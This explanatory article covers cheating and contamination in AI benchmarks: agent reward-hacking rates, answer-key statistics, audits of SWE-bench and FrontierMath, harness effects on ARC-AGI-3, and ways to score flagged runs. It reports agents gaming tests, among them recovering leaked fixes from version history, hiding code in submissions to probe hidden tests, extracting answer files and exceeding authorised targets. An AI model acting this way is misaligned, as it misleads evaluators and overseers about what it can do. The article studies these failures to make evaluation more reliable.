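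Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents on three sizes of dataset, with ten runs for each combination of task type, size and prompt. They asked only for a good score in one prompt, and in the other they also prohibited shortcuts such as relying on leaked or duplicated data. They used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to judge whether each submitted program was "reward hacking", meaning that it got a high score without achieving the task's purpose.

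| Agent | Judged as reward hacking, score-only prompt | With the added rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rate across both prompts was 57.1%. Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%. The added rule had little effect on most agents, unlike the strict prompt in GPT-5's LiveCodeBench runs, and only GPT-5.4 improved greatly.

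The two judges agreed on 93.6% of the runs, and a third judge from a model family not under test gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%. The hidden scores also fit these judgements, but they don't independently confirm them, because the judges saw the scores before deciding. On the coin-flip task, programs judged as reward hacking typically did 25 percentage points worse on the hidden set, compared with half a point for the others.

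The 57.1% does not measure deliberate cheating alone, because Prasad and colleagues told the judges to count a program with clean code if it showed the same gap between public and hidden scores. An agent could produce such a gap by following its instructions to keep every change that improved the public score. In the smallest version of the coin-flip task, the public set has 20 rows. If an agent tries ten unrelated guessing rules on it, the best of them will get at least 14 rows right about 45% of the time. The agent would keep that rule, but the rule's advantage would disappear on the hidden set.

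This problem does not explain the overall result, since the judges flagged only 16.3% of runs on the coin-flip task, compared with 82.5% on the task with shared sources and 72.5% on the one with near-copies. An agent might also use the shortcut unknowingly on those two tasks, because many standard methods predict a value from similar rows. But for six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs flagged by both judges showed some awareness of the shortcut, according to another model that read them. The runs with the added rule are better evidence of rule-breaking, because the agent was warned about these shortcuts only in those runs.

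An optional shortcut also brings in a factor that matters less when the tests are in plain view, because the agent has to find it first:

P(uses the shortcut) = P(finds it) × P(uses it, having found it)

An agent that finds half of the shortcuts and uses half of those has a cheating rate of 25%. If a newer agent finds all of them but is no more willing to use them, its rate is 50%. *CheatBench* (2026) measures finding and using shortcuts separately by planting clues in tasks such as working out where a photograph was taken. The older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and also acted on a smaller share of those they found. Being better at finding clues therefore does not fully explain the newer models' higher rates.

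Evaluators can also study shortcuts that nobody planted. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and in one experiment it gave them internet access but told them not to cheat. For the three stronger models, a panel of nine model judges flagged 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code. This setup is closer to ordinary use than a planted shortcut, but the count depends entirely on the judges, since no altered test or hidden dataset independently shows a violation.

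## When a perfect score is evidence of cheating

*ImpossibleBench* consists entirely of tasks that an honest solver should fail. Ordinary tests contain a few such items by accident, usually because somebody recorded a wrong answer or wrote a faulty check. The honest ceiling is the highest score to expect from a solver without the answer key, and faulty items can bring it below 100%.

Suppose the plumbing team publishes 100 questions, each with ten options, and the answer key is wrong for six of them. The correct answer to one question about a tank is 30, but the key lists 83 because of a typo. A solver who does the calculation picks 30 and loses the mark, while a model that has seen the key may pick 83 and gain the mark.

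If a test has n items, and aᵢ is the probability that a fully competent honest solver gets the mark for item i, then

honest ceiling = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

For a sound item, a is 1. For an item with a wrong key, a is the probability that the solver happens to give the same wrong answer. If a is 0.1 for each of the six questions with wrong keys, the ceiling is (94 + 0.6) / 100, or 94.6%.

Similarly, a faulty check in a coding test lowers *a* for that task if it rejects some correct programs. A check that accepts incomplete programs leaves *a* at 1 but raises the scores of weaker solvers, so an evaluator has to know which fault a task has before calculating a ceiling.

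The ceiling is an average, so a lucky solver can beat it. With six wrong keys, a solver who knows all the right answers will score 97 or more about 1.6% of the time, and will get a perfect score about once in a million attempts.

### What six wrong keys can show

Suppose a model matches all six wrong keys. To work out how likely it is that the model saw the key, the plumbing team needs three numbers. Say that an exposed model matches each wrong key with probability 0.8, that an honest one does so with probability 0.1, and that 1% of models are exposed. If the matches are independent, Bayes' rule gives

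P(exposed | six matches) = (0.01 × 0.8⁶) / (0.01 × 0.8⁶ + 0.99 × 0.1⁶) ≈ 99.96%

Suppose honest solvers make the same mistake as the key half the time. Among 1,000 models, 10 are exposed, and about 2.6 of those match all six keys. About 15.5 of the 990 honest models also match all six, so a model that matches them all has only about a 14.5% chance of having been exposed.

| Wrong keys matched | Probability of exposure if honest solvers match 10% of the time | If they match 50% of the time |
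|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.96% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 1.0% |

Matching a wrong answer key is much better evidence of cheating when the error is a typo than when it comes from a common misconception. No calculation leads to 83, so an honest solver could only guess it. If the key were 42.5 instead, the time to empty the whole tank, many honest solvers might make the same mistake as the question's writer.

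The calculation also assumes that an honest solver's errors are independent. If the plumbing team used one wrong conversion factor in all six questions, a model that makes the same mistake will match all six keys. If 5% of honest models make that mistake, the probability of exposure after six matches is about 5%.

DyePack avoids both problems by drawing its wrong answers at random, so the rate at which a model that never saw the test would match them is known. The plumbing team's errors are accidental, so it has to estimate that rate, for example by giving the six questions to people or to models that finished training before the test existed. It should also decide which answers in the key are wrong before it looks at the suspect model's answers.

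The total score matters less than which answers match the key. A model that matches all six wrong keys but misses six of the sound questions scores 94%. That total doesn't look suspicious, but the six matches are as suspicious as they would be with a perfect score.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, a model sees a bug report and the project's code but not the tests that will grade its fix. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 struggled with.

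In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker Pylint import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One such task is based on a change to the maths library SymPy that fixed three bugs. The tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. A further 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

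If an honest solver could not pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, it could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the overall score was not suspicious. The results on individual tasks were, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

Not all of those 31 passes prove exposure, because a model can sometimes guess what a hidden test requires. OpenAI does not say how many attempts GPT-5.2 had. A model with a 2% chance of guessing the right function name on each attempt has a 73% chance of guessing it at least once in 64 attempts. The "edit_only" case is stronger evidence of exposure because the model's reasoning drew on the release notes.

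OpenAI looked for further evidence with an automated recall probe. It gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, reference fix and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each one. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the questioned model revealed. When the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

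In one of those examples, GPT-5.2 got part of a sentence about a missing username and returned the exact condition from the fix, which also covers a missing password. Gemini got only a task identifier and reproduced details of the task's description and fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word.

The Claude example is weaker evidence than it appears. The fix deleted that comment, so it must already have been in Astropy's code, and a model could have learned it from any older copy of the library. OpenAI also reports no control, such as running the same probe on tasks newer than the models, so the probe's false positive rate is unknown. OpenAI says models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but gives no figures.

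### What "broken" means in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, partly because no model had reproduced a complete fix from it word for word. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation, as it explains in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

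An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined them by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

A score of 80.3% does not by itself prove cheating, because the roughly 30% of tasks that OpenAI calls "broken" do not limit an honest solver to about 70%. Some of these tasks are harder to pass than they should be, since their tests are too strict or their prompts are misleading or leave out requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task that asks for one space where the hidden test expects two. Other tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass, and these tasks do not lower the score an honest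 solver can reach.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Ceiling if an honest solver fails all of them | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Tasks whose main fault is a lenient test | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Ceiling if an honest solver passes those | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The top score, 80.3%, is still 3.6 to 5 points above the corrected ceilings. However, a strict test rejects many correct solutions but not necessarily all of them. An honest solver that passed every other task would need to pass only about 15% to 20% of the remaining broken tasks to reach that score. The score is therefore possible without cheating, but only for a model that makes almost no mistakes on the sound tasks.

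Another audit suggests a similar ceiling. Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, had a language model judge solutions to 30 random SWE-bench Pro tasks. According to VentureBeat, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones. At that rate, a solver that was always right would score about 76%. With only 30 tasks, this estimate could easily be off by 15 points, so it is too imprecise to show whether 80.3% is too high.

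Records of what the agents did are better evidence of leakage. Cursor's audit found Claude Opus 4.8 retrieving existing fixes, and the model's score fell from 87.1%, far above the corrected ceilings, to 73.0%, just below them, when it had no access to those fixes. This is what one would expect if leaked fixes had raised the model's score above the ceilings, although the close fit may be partly luck because the two audits used different set-ups.

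Leaks help some models more than others. At a 2026 conference run by AI Engineer, a speaker reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover fixes from the version history in 25% of the runs examined and Opus 4.7 in 18%. The rate was about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT models. These figures count attempts rather than successes, and the speaker gave no exact number of runs. The Decoder reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models copied solutions. With DeepSWE in its place, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

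### High scores that need no such explanation

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got all but one right, scoring 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. Such a score would have been alarming on the original version, because some of its problems contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a major update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, according to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

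If each of those 19 faults had made the recorded answer unreachable, the highest possible score on the old version without cheating would have been 62%. The true limit was probably higher, since some faults may not have affected the answer. On the corrected version, there is no known reason why a model couldn't get everything right without cheating, so 97.6% is not suspicious in itself.

A model's score could still be inflated by exposure to the test problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. Comparing results on the two sets is a simple check for inflation. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. It therefore solved 25% of the held-back problems and 11% of the others, the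 opposite of what exposure would produce, although the numbers are small.

Astra's high score limits how much of it exposure could explain. If OpenAI's access hasn't changed since then, Astra must have solved at least 12 problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have, even if all seven deleted problems and the one Astra missed came from the held-back group.

Epoch has also built a test with no answer key to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, consists of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. The gap between this score and its 97.6% on Tier 4 is not evidence that it cheated on Tier 4, because mathematicians had already solved the Tier 4 problems but not these.

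A perfect score may also result from a change in the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that a model must learn by playing. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the program that passes information between the model and the test. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model need not repeat work.

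Better memory is a plausible explanation for the gap. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was kept, whereas no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. If Astra had instead memorised the games in training, its score would probably have been higher on both harnesses.

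TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. It also corrects a common comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. An evaluator who saw only those two scores might suspect a leak, although the main difference was the set-up.

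Human players completed these levels without an answer key, so a high score is possible without cheating. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. A player can learn the rules and then plan a short route, so this result is less suspicious than it would be in a game where efficient play depended on hidden information.

Perfect scores are also unremarkable when the solver can see the cases. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 long engineering tasks with practice cases and graded the results on hidden ones. In one task, agents had to detect bearing faults in machines that their program had not seen. Every submission scored perfectly on the practice data but far lower on the hidden machines. Across the tasks where practice and hidden scores could be compared, the average gap was 18 points. As in *BaitBench*, such a gap does not show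 that an agent broke any rule.

### What to do with a suspect score

A perfect score alone may not be evidence of ability. *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley showed an agent could get near-perfect scores on several well-known benchmarks by exploiting weaknesses in the grading instead of solving the tasks. An evaluator with a suspect score therefore has to find out how the model got it, usually by reading the transcripts, and then decide what to do with the affected items.

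Suppose an agent passes 80 of the plumbing team's 100 tasks, and the transcripts show that it cheated on 20 of those. The team has several options:

- Count the 20 as failures, for a score of 60%.
- Leave them out, for a score of 60 out of 80, or 75%.
- Count them as passes, for a score of 80%.
- Remove the leak and run the 20 tasks again, for a score somewhere between 60% and 80%.

Counting the 20 tasks on which the agent cheated as failures penalises it for any it could have solved honestly. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck. Only a rerun measures how many the agent can solve without cheating. In Anthropic's BrowseComp correction, the model still got eight of the 11 flagged questions right on the rerun, so treating all 11 as failures would have lowered the score by nearly four times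 as much as the rerun did.

The choice made an enormous difference when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR reports a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates:

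| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest because the estimates depend on a small number of very long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. If METR counts the model's cheating on such tasks as success, little evidence remains of the task length at which its success rate falls to half. If METR leaves those runs out, several of the most informative tasks have no data, and the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

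METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says it understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

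The rate of detected cheating was higher than for any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software, though METR adds that prompts and task wording can also affect this rate. OpenAI reports that in its own test with difficult or impossible tasks and no production safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This only partly reassures us about Astra's scores elsewhere, since *CheatBench* found that Astra acted on planted clues more readily than older models.

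It is better to close the leak before the test. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks network access and deletes any version history dated after each bug report, as its *SWE-bench Verified* explains. The AI company Poolside found leaks of this kind, or answers that a web search could find, in all four coding benchmarks it used for its Laguna models. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside removed the leaked history before running the tests, then had a judge model and staff look for cheating. They found no significant cases, but the judge looked only for these specific strategies, so it could have missed an agent that cheated in another way.

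The right correction for a faulty item also depends on the fault. In January 2026, Epoch found problems with two Tier 4 questions in the old version of FrontierMath. One had a faulty grading program, so Epoch could regrade the existing answers. The other question was itself wrong, so Epoch corrected it and reran every model that had scored over 10%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Regrading the old answers would have been unfair, since the models had answered a different question. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected one.

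An attempt to cheat does not necessarily raise a score. Cole and colleagues had language models review all 2,912 runs of OWE-Bench, then checked by hand every case the models flagged. They found attempts in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Changing the grading code never helped, because the graders ran a clean copy on a separate system. GPT-6.1 Sol tried to work out the hidden test data by guessing the numbers used to generate it, and failed. Gemini 4 Argon wrote shortcuts for functions in the practice programs, but its solution failed the hidden checks. Argon had the highest rate of attempts, 5.3%, and came eighth of the 14 models.

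Eight attempts did earn some credit, and Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero. This lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and left the ranking unchanged. On their scale, zero is the score of the unimproved starting solution, so an agent that cheats scores the same as one that achieves nothing. PostTrainBench, in which agents train small language models, similarly gives a flagged run the score of the untrained starting model.

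A benchmark can also report cheating separately from the result. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ignore the outcome and score only the record of how an agent worked. A run with k instances of manipulating the evaluation gets 1/(1 + k) for honesty, so one instance halves the score however long the run was. They decided against dividing by the number of actions because one instance would then hardly count in a long run. A separate score avoids guessing how an agent would have done without cheating, but it depends on the judge model recognising each violation.
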